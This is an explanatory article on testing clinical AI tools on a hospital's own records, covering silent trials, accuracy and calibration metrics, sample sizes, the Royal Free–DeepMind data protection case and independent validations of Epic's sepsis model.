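# Testing Clinical AI on Hospital Records That Cannot Be Shared

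## How a hospital tests an AI tool on its own records

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) tools to look for disease on scans and to warn staff about patients who may be getting worse. A developer usually trains a tool on records from a few hospitals and then sells it to many others, where it can be less accurate because the scanners, laboratory routines and patients are different. Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, compare this problem with antibiotic resistance. Hospitals keep local tables of which drugs work because bacteria in different cities may not respond to the same drugs. Awais and Rehman want a similar local record for every AI tool a radiology department runs.

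Local validation means testing an AI tool on a hospital's own patients and records, before or during use there. External validation means testing a tool on data from places that did not supply its training data, whoever does the testing. A hospital that tests a purchased tool on its own patients is usually doing both. Federated evaluation means sending the same model to several hospitals, running it on each one's records, and collecting only the results.

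Professional bodies now expect hospitals to test AI tools locally. The American College of Radiology's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026) tells imaging departments to run local acceptance testing before they use a tool. In *ESR Essentials*, a guide for European radiologists, Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) recommend it even for tools with the CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the European Union. They write that the mark implies that a tool is safe but does not imply that it is clinically useful.

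### Patients and the reference standard

The hospital starts by choosing patients who resemble those the tool will be used on. A tool for emergency head scans needs a test set from the emergency department that includes scans from all the department's scanners. The simplest method is to take every eligible patient over some period. For an uncommon disease, this yields many patients without the disease and few with it, so many hospitals prefer to search their archives for known cases and add a sample of people without the disease. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* supports this method. Test sets with extra cancers gave results statistically similar to those from complete groups of screened women, provided the researchers reweighted the figures to the real proportion of cancers.

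The next step is to set the reference standard, the diagnosis that the hospital treats as correct when it scores the tool. It may come from a biopsy, an expert panel, a later scan or the radiologist's original report. All later calculations depend on it, and its weak points are easy to overlook. For example, *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* points out that many tuberculosis screening studies of people without symptoms offered a sputum test only to those whose chest X-ray already looked suspicious. These studies could not count people who had tuberculosis but a nearly normal X-ray, so they made the software look more sensitive than it is.

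### Past records or a silent run

Once the hospital has settled on the patients and diagnoses, it can run the tool on past records. This is quick because the outcomes are already known. But old records differ from live ones in that they include results that arrived late and have often been converted for research.

A silent run avoids this. The hospital runs the tool on current patients and hides its output from staff. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for such runs in pathology, adds that the model must stay unchanged throughout. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent run at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. The model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions, and the hospital hid each prediction from clinicians until it could compare the prediction with the actual stay.

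A silent run at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto caught a failure that testing on the original data had missed. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used kidney ultrasound to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. On a random fifth of the original data, its AUROC, a measure of ranking where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.90. In the silent run, its AUROC was 0.50, and it flagged all 523 kidneys.

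The team first suspected that the problem was the patients' age, because they were younger than those in the training data. Adding age and the side of the affected kidney to the model's inputs raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, which testing on the original files could not have revealed. The training images were JPEGs, but many of the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.85. A second silent run, after retraining, gave 0.91.

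*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent evaluations among 891 articles published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported the usual accuracy figures, but far fewer described checking the tool's output against what was clinically true of the patients in that setting. Without that check, a silent evaluation mostly tests whether the tool is properly connected to the hospital's systems. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that no formal guidelines exist for silent evaluations.

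### Scoring the tool

Suppose a small hospital runs a tool for lung clots on 1,000 chest scans. The tool estimates the risk of a clot for each scan, and the reference standard shows a clot in 30 scans. The counts below are invented.

| Risk from the tool | Average risk in the group | Scans with a clot | Scans without a clot | Share with a clot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 80% | 18 | 18 | 50% |
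| 10% to 50% | 20% | 9 | 79 | 10% |
| 1% to 10% | 2% | 2 | 198 | 1% |
| Under 1% | 0.3% | 1 | 675 | 0.1% |
| All scans | | 30 | 970 | 3% |

The hospital sets the threshold, the score above which the tool raises an alert, at 10%. The tool then raises alerts for scans in the top two rows.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition that the tool flags. Here it is 27 of 30, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition that the tool leaves unflagged. Here it is 873 of 970, also 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. The tool flags 27 scans with a clot and 97 without, so the PPV is 27 of 124, or 22%. Nearly four in five alerts are false, even though sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

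The reason is that clots are rare in this group, and PPV depends on how common the condition is (its prevalence):

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

Klontzas and colleagues calculate the positive predictive value (PPV) of a real tool for finding unsuspected lung clots, which has a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 95%. Studies for regulators commonly include about as many ill patients as healthy ones, and at that prevalence the tool's PPV is 95%. At a hospital where 3% of scans show a clot, the same tool with the same sensitivity has a PPV of 37%. A hospital that knows its own prevalence can do this calculation before buying a tool.

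AUROC is the chance that a random patient with the condition gets a higher score than a random patient without it. The 30 scans with a clot and the 970 without make 29,100 pairs. The clot scan is in a higher row of the table in 26,343 pairs, and the two scans share a row in 2,106, each of which counts as half. The AUROC is therefore about 0.94.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates, and the invented tool is poorly calibrated. Among scans with an average predicted risk of 80%, only half had a clot. Across all 1,000 scans, the predicted risks add up to about 52 clots, compared with 30 actual clots. A doctor who takes the percentage at face value will overestimate the danger, even though the tool ranks patients well. An excellent AUROC doesn't rule out poor calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

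### Setting the threshold, deciding and repeating

If the hospital raises the threshold to 50%, only the top row triggers alerts. Sensitivity falls to 60% and PPV rises to 50%. If it lowers the threshold to 1%, the tool catches 29 of the 30 clots but sends 324 alerts. The AUROC is 0.94 at every threshold. The best setting depends on how harmful a missed clot is compared with a needless alarm, which is a medical judgement. Kwong and colleagues aimed for 90% sensitivity because a missed obstruction would be particularly harmful. Klontzas and colleagues warn against uncritical use of the Youden index, a popular formula for picking a threshold, because it weighs sensitivity and specificity equally.

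A threshold chosen on other data can make a tool miss most cases. *Validating the effectiveness of an AI algorithm for pulmonary tuberculosis screening* reports a test of software on a new kind of image, the positioning picture taken before a chest CT scan. At 0.350, the threshold that had worked best in earlier testing, the software found 16.6% of tuberculosis cases. At 0.111 it found 61.2%, but specificity fell from 98.8% to 71.7%. The AUROC was a mediocre 0.719 at both thresholds, so the change only partly fixed the problem. The researchers also chose 0.111 using the same images they tested it on, which tends to make results look better than they would on new patients. A hospital can avoid this by setting the threshold on one group of patients and checking it on another.

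The World Health Organization recommends local studies to set the threshold for tuberculosis software in each population, and *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* is a toolkit for running them. Some tools have a fixed threshold, so a hospital that wants a different one has to ask the vendor. Awais and Rehman would let hospitals adjust thresholds where the product and local governance permit, but they say retraining the model almost always requires the vendor and a regulatory review.

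After the test, the hospital can accept the tool, accept it with a new threshold, limit it to certain scanners or patients, or reject it. It should write down the pass mark before it sees the scores, because almost any result looks acceptable to a department that has already paid for the software. It also needs to name the person who can switch the tool off.

Testing has to continue, since a new scanner or a software update can make the earlier results unreliable. The PACS-AI platform, which runs imaging models inside the hospital, logs the inputs, outputs and model version for every scan. When performance crosses a set limit, the platform returns the model to silent testing, and if the problem persists it rolls the model back, according to *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026). Hospitals without such a system can still count alerts and review the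 cases where the radiologist and the tool disagree.

### How many cases a hospital needs

The sensitivity of 90% in the table rests on 30 patients. Had the tool missed two more, it would have been 83%. Statisticians express this looseness as a 95% interval, a range calculated so that 95 out of 100 such ranges would contain the true value. One standard method, the Wilson interval, gives its two ends as

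$$\frac{x + \tfrac{1}{2}z^2}{n + z^2} \pm \frac{z}{n + z^2}\sqrt{\frac{x(n - x)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4}}$$

where $n$ is the number of cases, $x$ is how many of them the tool found and $z$ is 1.96. For 27 of 30 the interval runs from about 74% to 97%. For 270 of 300 it runs from about 86% to 93%. The smaller test cannot separate a tool that misses one clot in four from a tool that misses one in thirty.

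Sensitivity depends only on the patients with the condition, so the 970 healthy patients in the table do not narrow its interval. They do narrow the interval for specificity, to between 88% and 92%. The hospital therefore has only a rough estimate of how often the tool misses a clot, though it knows fairly precisely how often the tool raises a false alarm.

A precise estimate also takes many cases. The width of the interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes about four times as many. Worse tools need more cases than good ones. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports that estimating sensitivity to within five points either way, at the looser 90% level, takes 99 positive cases when the true sensitivity is 90% and 170 when it is 80%.

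At a prevalence of 3%, a hospital needs about 10,000 scans to collect 300 cases. At 1,000 scans a year, that takes ten years, and by then the hospital would have replaced its scanners and probably the tool. *Deep Learning-Based Algorithm for Automatic Detection of Pulmonary Embolism* reports a required sample of 137 scans with a clot to show a sensitivity of at least 80%, given an expected sensitivity of 90%. The study could draw on a teleradiology company that served 228 American sites, but a hospital doing 1,000 scans a year would need four and a half years to collect that many cases. Most guidance recommends breaking the results down by scanner or by age group, which leaves fewer cases in each group. If the tool finds 9 of 10 cases in a group, the confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 60% to 98%.

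Many hospitals do far less testing. *Practical implementation of AI in a non‐academic, non‐commercial Pathology laboratory* describes a laboratory that compared a commercial tool with the established diagnoses on 20 of its own cases and found complete agreement. The 95% Wilson interval for 20 out of 20 is 84% to 100%. The laboratory stopped at 20 cases because a published guide recommends that number and because the laboratory's pathologists still look at every slide themselves, with and without the AI's markings. Those are fair reasons for using the tool as a second check, but as evidence of accuracy, 20 cases can do little more than rule out a very bad tool.

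Hospitals can lack the staff as well as the cases to test an AI tool. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* lists missing infrastructure, too few dedicated staff and small samples among the obstacles at rural hospitals. Health workers interviewed for *Local validation*, Health Education England's guidance page for the National Health Service (NHS), doubted that every site could sustain local testing.

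### Why neither the records nor the models travel

Ten small hospitals with 30 cases each would have 300 if they pooled their records. But pooling would require sending records outside the hospitals that hold them, and different rules apply to that.

A hospital may usually use its own records for its own work, which generally includes checking a tool it means to use. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS trust that ran a chest X-ray tool in a silent run and could approve the exercise internally as a service evaluation, a review of its own service. Disclosing records to another organisation is more restricted. In the United States, the main health privacy law, HIPAA, generally requires a contract with a vendor that handles identifiable records on the hospital's behalf, and it limits many disclosures to the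 minimum necessary. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry coalition, advises hospitals to specify in their contracts what a recipient may do with exported data and to reserve the right to audit it. Each agreement takes time and legal work. Patients who accept their own hospital using their scans may also object when a company profits from them.

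Patients can sometimes be identified even after their names are removed. An age, an admission date and a rare diagnosis can together identify one person, particularly in a small town, and software can reconstruct a face from a head scan. Uncommon cases are the easiest to recognise, and they are also the ones a pooled test needs most. HIPAA does not cover properly de-identified records, but the Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI still tell hospitals to watch for re-identification and to forbid it by contract.

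The vendor could instead send the model to the hospital, but vendors often keep their models secret. A trained model is expensive to develop but easy to copy, and a competitor who obtained the file would save most of the development cost. Vendors therefore tend to supply sealed software or run the model on their own servers, which again requires the hospital to send records out. Either way, the hospital sees the model's scores but little of how it produces them.

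The results are much easier to share. A count such as "27 of 30" identifies no patients and reveals nothing about how the model works. But it makes sense to combine two hospitals' counts only if both ran the same version of the tool at the same threshold, and chose patients and determined their diagnoses in the same way.

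## The Royal Free and DeepMind: patient records used to test an alert

In 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs hospitals in north London, began sending identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google. The trust wanted an app, later named Streams, that would warn doctors when a patient was developing acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The app had to be tested before doctors could rely on it, and in 2017 the UK's data protection regulator ruled that the trust had broken the law by using patients' records for the tests.

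### What the trust sent

*Prismall v Google UK* (Williams, 2023), a High Court judgment on a later lawsuit, gives the fullest account of the arrangement. Much of that account comes from Cían Hughes, a doctor who helped build Streams, and the other side disputed little of it.

The trust signed an information sharing agreement with Google on 29 September 2015. Besides kidney alerts, the agreement mentioned detection, diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems". It let the company anonymise the data for research and ran for two years.

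The records were mostly messages that the trust's computers generated automatically when a patient arrived, when a doctor ordered a test and when the result came back. A message could include the patient's name, address, date of birth and ethnic origin, and sometimes a note typed by a member of staff. The law firm Linklaters, which later audited the project, found an average of more than 100 messages per patient. The trust already had a feed of this kind running to University College London for an earlier kidney project. In October 2015 it had the feed switched to DeepMind, because that was easier than building a new one, and it also supplied past records going back up to four years.

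DeepMind kept the data on its own servers in locked cages at a British data centre, and only a few of its staff had access. But nobody asked the patients, told them or offered them a way to opt out.

### A fixed rule, not a learned model

Streams applied a decision tree that the NHS had issued for all its hospitals, and did not use AI. The tree compares a patient's new result for creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, with earlier results going back up to a year. A rise to one and a half times the usual level triggers an alert. The app also showed doctors the patient's records on a phone, so they did not have to search several hospital systems.

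DeepMind hoped to replace the rule with a learned model. In October 2015 it asked an NHS research ethics committee to approve a machine-learning study, arguing that the national rule missed some cases and raised false alarms in others. The committee approved it within two weeks. DeepMind says it never pursued the study and used the Royal Free's identifiable records only for Streams.

The case still matters for AI because data protection law governs what an organisation does with people's records, and the regulator's findings would have been the same if Streams had contained a neural network. A hospital that tests a learned model on its patients' records has to answer the same questions. If the vendor also wants to train on those records, that further use needs its own justification.

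### How DeepMind and the trust tested the app

DeepMind began testing with thousands of fictitious patients. It then worked with the trust's laboratory and IT staff to send made-up records through a live feed and check that alerts appeared when they should.

Between December 2015 and December 2016, doctors at the Royal Free tested a pre-release version of Streams on real patients, comparing the kidney injuries it detected with those they found in their normal work. Hughes estimated that this involved 200 to 300 patients, all under the care of the kidney team. The tests exposed problems with the way hospital data reached the app. DeepMind recreated the problems with invented cases, fixed them and repeated all three stages. Streams went live in February 2017.

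Williams reports no accuracy figures from these tests, so another hospital could not have compared its own results with them. This matters less than it would for a learned model, because every NHS hospital was supposed to apply the same rule, and the Royal Free mainly needed to know whether the rule was receiving the right blood results.

The trust stopped using Streams for kidney alerts in about November 2019 and had dropped the app entirely by the end of January 2023. Hughes put the total at about 52,000 alerts, which shows heavy use but not how many alerts were right or changed a patient's treatment.

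### What the regulator found

On 3 July 2017, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, announced that the trust had breached four of the eight principles in the Data Protection Act 1998. It ruled against the trust because the trust decided how the records were used and DeepMind acted on its instructions.

The most basic breach was that the trust lacked a legal basis for using the records. It said it was using them for patients' direct care, to which patients implicitly consent, but the ICO did not accept that testing an app was direct care. The trust therefore had no consent and could not justify using the records under the duty of confidence that English law places on anyone who holds medical information.

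The same principle requires organisations to treat people fairly, which depends partly on what those people would expect. Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law* reports the ICO's example of someone who had visited accident and emergency once in the previous five years. That person would not expect a technology company to hold their record to test a phone app. In the ICO's announcement, *Royal Free* (2017), the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, said the trust "could and should have been far more transparent".

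Another principle bars organisations from using more data than they need, and the trust had not shown that testing required 1.6 million records. That number looks especially large beside Hughes's estimate of 200 to 300 patients, which he gave only later, in the lawsuit.

The remaining breaches had two causes. Patients had a legal right to object to some uses of their data, but they could not exercise it because they had not been told about those uses. The 2015 agreement also did too little to control what DeepMind could do with the records.

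The ICO asked the trust to sign an undertaking to do four things:

- establish a proper legal basis for the project and for any future trial;
- explain how it would respect its duty of confidence in future trials;
- complete a privacy impact assessment, with specific steps to keep patients informed;
- commission an audit of the trial and give the ICO the results.

The ICO did not fine the trust. At the time it could fine an organisation up to £500,000, but only for a breach likely to cause substantial damage or distress. According to A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017), this breach probably did not meet that test. The trust could keep using Streams while it put things right.

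### Was testing part of care?

The trust's defence rested on implied consent, which hospitals rely on every day. A doctor who sends a blood sample to the laboratory does not ask the patient to approve each person who will see the result, because the patient implicitly consents to the sharing that their treatment requires. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, defines direct care as activities that directly contribute to a person's diagnosis, care and treatment.

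In a letter to the National Data Guardian, who advises the NHS on confidentiality, Royal Free London (2016) argued that Streams fitted this definition because doctors would use it at the bedside, unlike a research tool that looks for trends across a population. Its purpose would stay the same even as the patients changed. The trust also stressed that DeepMind was only its data processor, a contractor handling the records on the trust's behalf.

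A trust that skipped testing on real records would also be taking a risk with its patients, because an app that handles invented records perfectly can still fail on a hospital's real ones, as this one did at first.

According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the ICO rejected the defence because the trust had first used the records to test an app and not to treat anyone, could have asked patients, and could have managed with far less data. The ICO did not object to testing itself. The National Data Guardian, Dame Fiona Caldicott, had already reached a similar view. She asked the trust in June 2016 whether the amount of sharing was proportionate, and in February 2017 she told it that the legal basis was inappropriate, as Digital Health's *DeepMind Health received NHS data on inappropriate legal basis, says Dame Caldicott* (2017) reported. She reasoned that doctors could not rely on an app still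 in testing, so the testing could not be care.

Linklaters disagreed, concluding in an audit finished in May 2018 that the trust had not breached its duty of confidence in testing or running Streams. Caldicott wrote to the ICO that August to dispute the conclusion about testing.

Five years later Williams partly agreed with Linklaters. She called Caldicott's view a "blanket proposition" and held that the side-by-side comparison was clearly an aspect of direct care. The kidney team was already treating those 200 to 300 patients, and the doctors saw the same information by a second route. But DeepMind had received the other records about 16 months before the app went live, when it may still have had wider plans for them, and she thought a claimant could realistically argue that this was not direct care.

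The ICO treated all 1.6 million records as part of the test, because DeepMind had loaded them into Streams for that purpose. Williams counted only the records that doctors opened. On either approach, the trust had a much better case for the few hundred patients under the kidney team than for everyone else. Williams's reading seems more practical for hospitals, since a rule that no test can count as care would make it hard to check a tool on the patients it is meant to help. But her judgment did not overturn the ICO's ruling, because she was deciding only whether a claim for damages could go ahead, while the ICO was applying data protection law.

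### *Prismall v Google*

Andrew Prismall, a former Royal Free patient, tried to win compensation for everyone whose records the trust had sent. He brought a representative action, in which one person sues for a group without each member having to join. English court rules allow this only if everyone in the group has the "same interest" in the claim.

His first claim, in 2021, relied on data protection law. He dropped it after the Supreme Court rejected a similar group claim against Google over the tracking of iPhone users, holding that each person would have to prove damage. In April 2022 he sued Google and DeepMind again, this time for misuse of private information. Courts can award damages for that wrong even when the only harm is that someone has lost control of their information.

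The new claim still had to succeed for every member of the group. Prismall's lawyers therefore asked only for the minimum sum that all 1.6 million could claim, so Williams had to consider the weakest case. In her example, a person went to a Royal Free hospital once, left without seeing anyone, and had already mentioned the visit on social media. The message recorded a name, part of an address and little or nothing about the illness. DeepMind stored it securely for up to a year, and nobody looked at it.

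She held that this person had no realistic prospect of showing a reasonable expectation of privacy, or of winning more than nominal damages. A patient with chronic kidney disease and years of detailed records would have had a far stronger claim, but once the court considered individual histories, the members no longer had the same interest. The claim failed on either approach, and she struck it out in May 2023. She also refused to let Prismall redefine the group. He could not easily limit it to people with sensitive records, because nobody knew who most of the members were or what their records contained.

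In the latest decision, *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (2024), the Court of Appeal dismissed Prismall's appeal on 11 December 2024. The court accepted that patients normally have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their medical notes, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Misuse of private information* (2024). But it said this was only a starting point, because the claim must also be serious enough and the facts differ from one patient to another. Pitt-Payne and Kosmin (2024), Prismall's barristers, quote the court's remark that group claims of this kind are "always going to be very difficult to bring".

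Neither court decided that the trust had been entitled to send the records. A lawyer quoted in City AM's *Court rejects appeal in data privacy class action against Google* pointed out that a patient can still sue alone, but she wondered whether the damages would make it worthwhile. In practice, that leaves the regulator as the main check on a hospital that uses too many records in a test.

### What a trust would do now

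A trust planning the same test today would have to justify the testing separately from the later use in care. The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) and the Data Protection Act 2018 replaced the 1998 Act but keep the requirements that the Royal Free breached. The maximum fine is now £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The trust would start with a data protection impact assessment, which the law requires before any high-risk use of personal data. The Royal Free did its assessment after the records had gone to DeepMind, and the ICO's *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case* told other trusts not to do the same. The assessment should state the purpose of each stage of testing and how many records it needs. The early stages can use invented records, as they did with Streams. The trust could then limit the test on real data to patients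 the testing team is already treating, and load no one else's records until the app is ready.

If the test goes beyond that team, the trust must deal with the duty of confidence as well as data protection law. It can ask patients for explicit consent or anonymise the data. Where neither is practical, it can apply for approval under section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006, which allows some uses of confidential records without consent. The independent Confidentiality Advisory Group advises on these applications. Patients in England can also use the national opt-out to stop their confidential information being used beyond their own care, and a trust relying on section 251 normally has to respect it.

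The trust also has to tell patients what it is doing. In 2020 the National Data Guardian made this an explicit principle of the NHS's confidentiality rules. A notice on a website may be enough for a small test by the patient's own doctors, but it is a weak basis for sending a million records to a company.

Even if the vendor's software ran inside the hospital, the trust would still be using the records and would need a legal basis for the test.

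## Epic's first sepsis model: results from separate hospitals

Epic Systems, an American company, makes the record software that more than half of US hospitals use. It includes a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals had switched the model on before anyone independent of the company published a test. Unlike the NHS kidney rule in Streams, the model was Epic's property, so independent tests had to come from its customers. Each hospital or group of hospitals tested the model on its own patients and published only the combined results.

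Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. Early treatment improves a patient's chances, but no single test proves that a patient has sepsis. Anyone testing a sepsis tool therefore needs a rule for deciding from the records which patients had sepsis and when it began. The choice of rule affected this model's results at least as much as the choice of hospital.

### A fixed formula

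The model is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each item in the patient's record by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_nx_n)}}$$

Each $x$ is a fact about the patient, such as age, temperature, a laboratory result or a drug order, and each $b$ is a fixed weight. "Penalised" means that training kept the weights small so that the formula would not fit chance patterns too closely. Epic trained the model on about 405,000 patient encounters (hospital stays or visits) at three unnamed health care organisations. The software updates the score, which ranges from 0 to 100, every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic recommended an alert threshold between 5 and 8 and left each hospital to choose.

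In an early test from Colorado, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019) compared the model with an existing warning score on 8,206 stays at five hospitals. Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.73, and the existing score had an AUROC of 0.62. At a threshold of 5, 44% of the patients Epic's model flagged had sepsis.

That PPV is high partly because sepsis was common in the study. The team counted any stay with a diagnosis code for sepsis, which gave a prevalence of 18%, against 7% in the Michigan test described below. One of the researchers also worked for Epic. The alerts also tended to be late. The score reached the threshold a median of seven hours after staff first drew blood for a lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

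### The Michigan test

In 2021 a team at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It covered 27,697 patients who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation, and its calibration was poor.

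At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of them. It caught 843 cases of sepsis and missed 1,709, for a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12%. Staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one with sepsis if they responded only to each patient's first alert. If they had reassessed patients every time the score passed 6, they would have needed 109 assessments to find one case of sepsis in the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

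An alert is most useful when staff have not already noticed the problem. Of the 843 patients the model caught, 660 received timely antibiotics. The model might have helped the other 183, or one in every 38 patients it flagged.

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, traced the gap between the two AUROCs to the definition of sepsis. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, published by the university's health policy institute (IHPI), he said Epic had relied on billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases doctors would recognise as sepsis, and when. The Michigan researchers used criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and excluded scores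 produced after a clinician had intervened. Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating, but he thought its definition was the wrong one for patients.

Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company called the Michigan set-up hypothetical and said a hospital has to tune the model before using it. It said a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to flag more possible cases, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. Epic also argued that the 183 patients showed the model's value.

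This is partly fair, since a hospital should choose a threshold for the people who will receive the alerts. But 6 lies within Epic's recommended range, and a higher threshold would have missed even more cases than the two thirds missed at 6. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which linked Epic's system to a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. Even alerts that are often wrong could save lives by making staff look harder for sepsis, but an association at one health system can have other causes.

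### Alerts that come after the doctor

Michigan researchers later tested the same model again on more records, covering 77,582 stays between October 2018 and December 2020. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) scored the model in three ways, using a threshold of 6 for sensitivity and PPV.

| Scores that counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
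|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture before the patient met the formal criteria. The model's inputs include antibiotics. A doctor who suspects sepsis and prescribes them can therefore raise the score, and an evaluation that counts scores from after the prescription credits the model with the doctor's diagnosis.

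The bottom row reports a hard test, because the record contains few results so early in a stay. But that test comes closest to what a doctor would want from a warning, and the AUROC of 0.47 is no better than guessing.

The share of correct alerts also depends on the time allowed for a prediction to come true. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two Houston emergency departments where the alerts were live. Only 7.6% of alerts were correct if sepsis had to occur within six hours. If sepsis at any point in the stay counted, 31.4% were correct, but half of those alerts came after sepsis had begun. Comparing the 31.4% with Michigan's 12% gives no grounds for concluding that the model works better in Houston.

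### Nine hospitals in one network

A research letter published in 2023 compared the model's performance across nine hospitals in a single network, which removes some of these differences. The letter covered more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

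Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) later obtained the results for each hospital from the researchers and published them in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

| Hospital | Encounters | Share with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
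| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |

A higher rate of sepsis does not lower the AUROC by itself, so the more likely cause is the patients without sepsis. On a cancer ward, many of them have fevers, low blood pressure and abnormal blood counts, and a formula based on those signs will be less able to rank them below the patients with sepsis. The researchers offered a similar explanation and suggested that sepsis models may be most useful at hospitals whose patients are less severely ill.

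The table supports this less firmly than the summary suggests. Hospitals A and B account for most of the pattern, and among the other seven the AUROC is only weakly related to the sepsis rate. Nine hospitals are also too few to separate the effects of cancer, sepsis and multiple illnesses, because the three tend to occur together.

A model can rank patients better at one hospital than at another and still give less useful alerts there, because PPV falls with prevalence. With Michigan's sensitivity and specificity, PPV would be about 21% where 12% of patients have sepsis and about 7% where 4% do. Better ranking at the second hospital would offset only part of that difference.

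The COVID-19 pandemic may also have affected the results, since all the records come from that period. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that the model's alerts jumped at the start of the pandemic even though the hospitals had fewer patients.

### Pooling the results

Patel and colleagues at Northwell Health, a New York health system, carried out a meta-analysis of Epic's prediction tools, combining the results of 22 earlier studies at 34 sites. Three of the studies concern the first sepsis model and supply eleven results: the nine in the table, the 0.63 from Michigan in 2021 and the 0.62 that Kamran and colleagues reported.

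Chance cannot explain a gap between AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.72 in samples of more than 170,000 encounters. This rules out the simplest way to combine the hospitals' figures, which assumes that the model has one true AUROC and that each hospital's figure differs from it only by chance. That method would give the largest hospitals the most weight, because chance affects their figures least.

Patel and colleagues therefore used a random-effects model, which lets each hospital have a true AUROC of its own:

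$$y_i = \mu + u_i + e_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the AUROC measured at hospital $i$ and $\mu$ is the average across hospitals. The term $u_i$ is the real difference between that hospital and the average, and $e_i$ is the error due to chance. The estimate of the average is a weighted mean:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{\sum w_i y_i}{\sum w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^2 + \tau^2}$$

The variance $s_i^2$ describes the chance error at hospital $i$, and $\tau^2$ describes how much the true AUROCs vary between hospitals. In these data $\tau^2$ is far larger, so all the weights are nearly equal. Hospital A gets hardly more weight than hospital H, which had a seventh as many encounters. The pooled AUROC is 0.65, the same as the plain average of the eleven figures.

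The heterogeneity index, $I^2$, is the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain. The calculation starts with $Q$, the sum of the results' squared distances from the average, each divided by that result's chance variance. If chance alone caused the variation, $Q$ would be about $k - 1$, where $k$ is the number of results.

$$I^2 = \frac{Q - (k - 1)}{Q}$$

For the sepsis model, $I^2$ is 99.7%, which corresponds to a $Q$ of roughly 3,300. With eleven results, chance alone would give a $Q$ of about 10. Nearly all the variation therefore reflects real differences, either in the hospitals or in how the researchers ran the tests.

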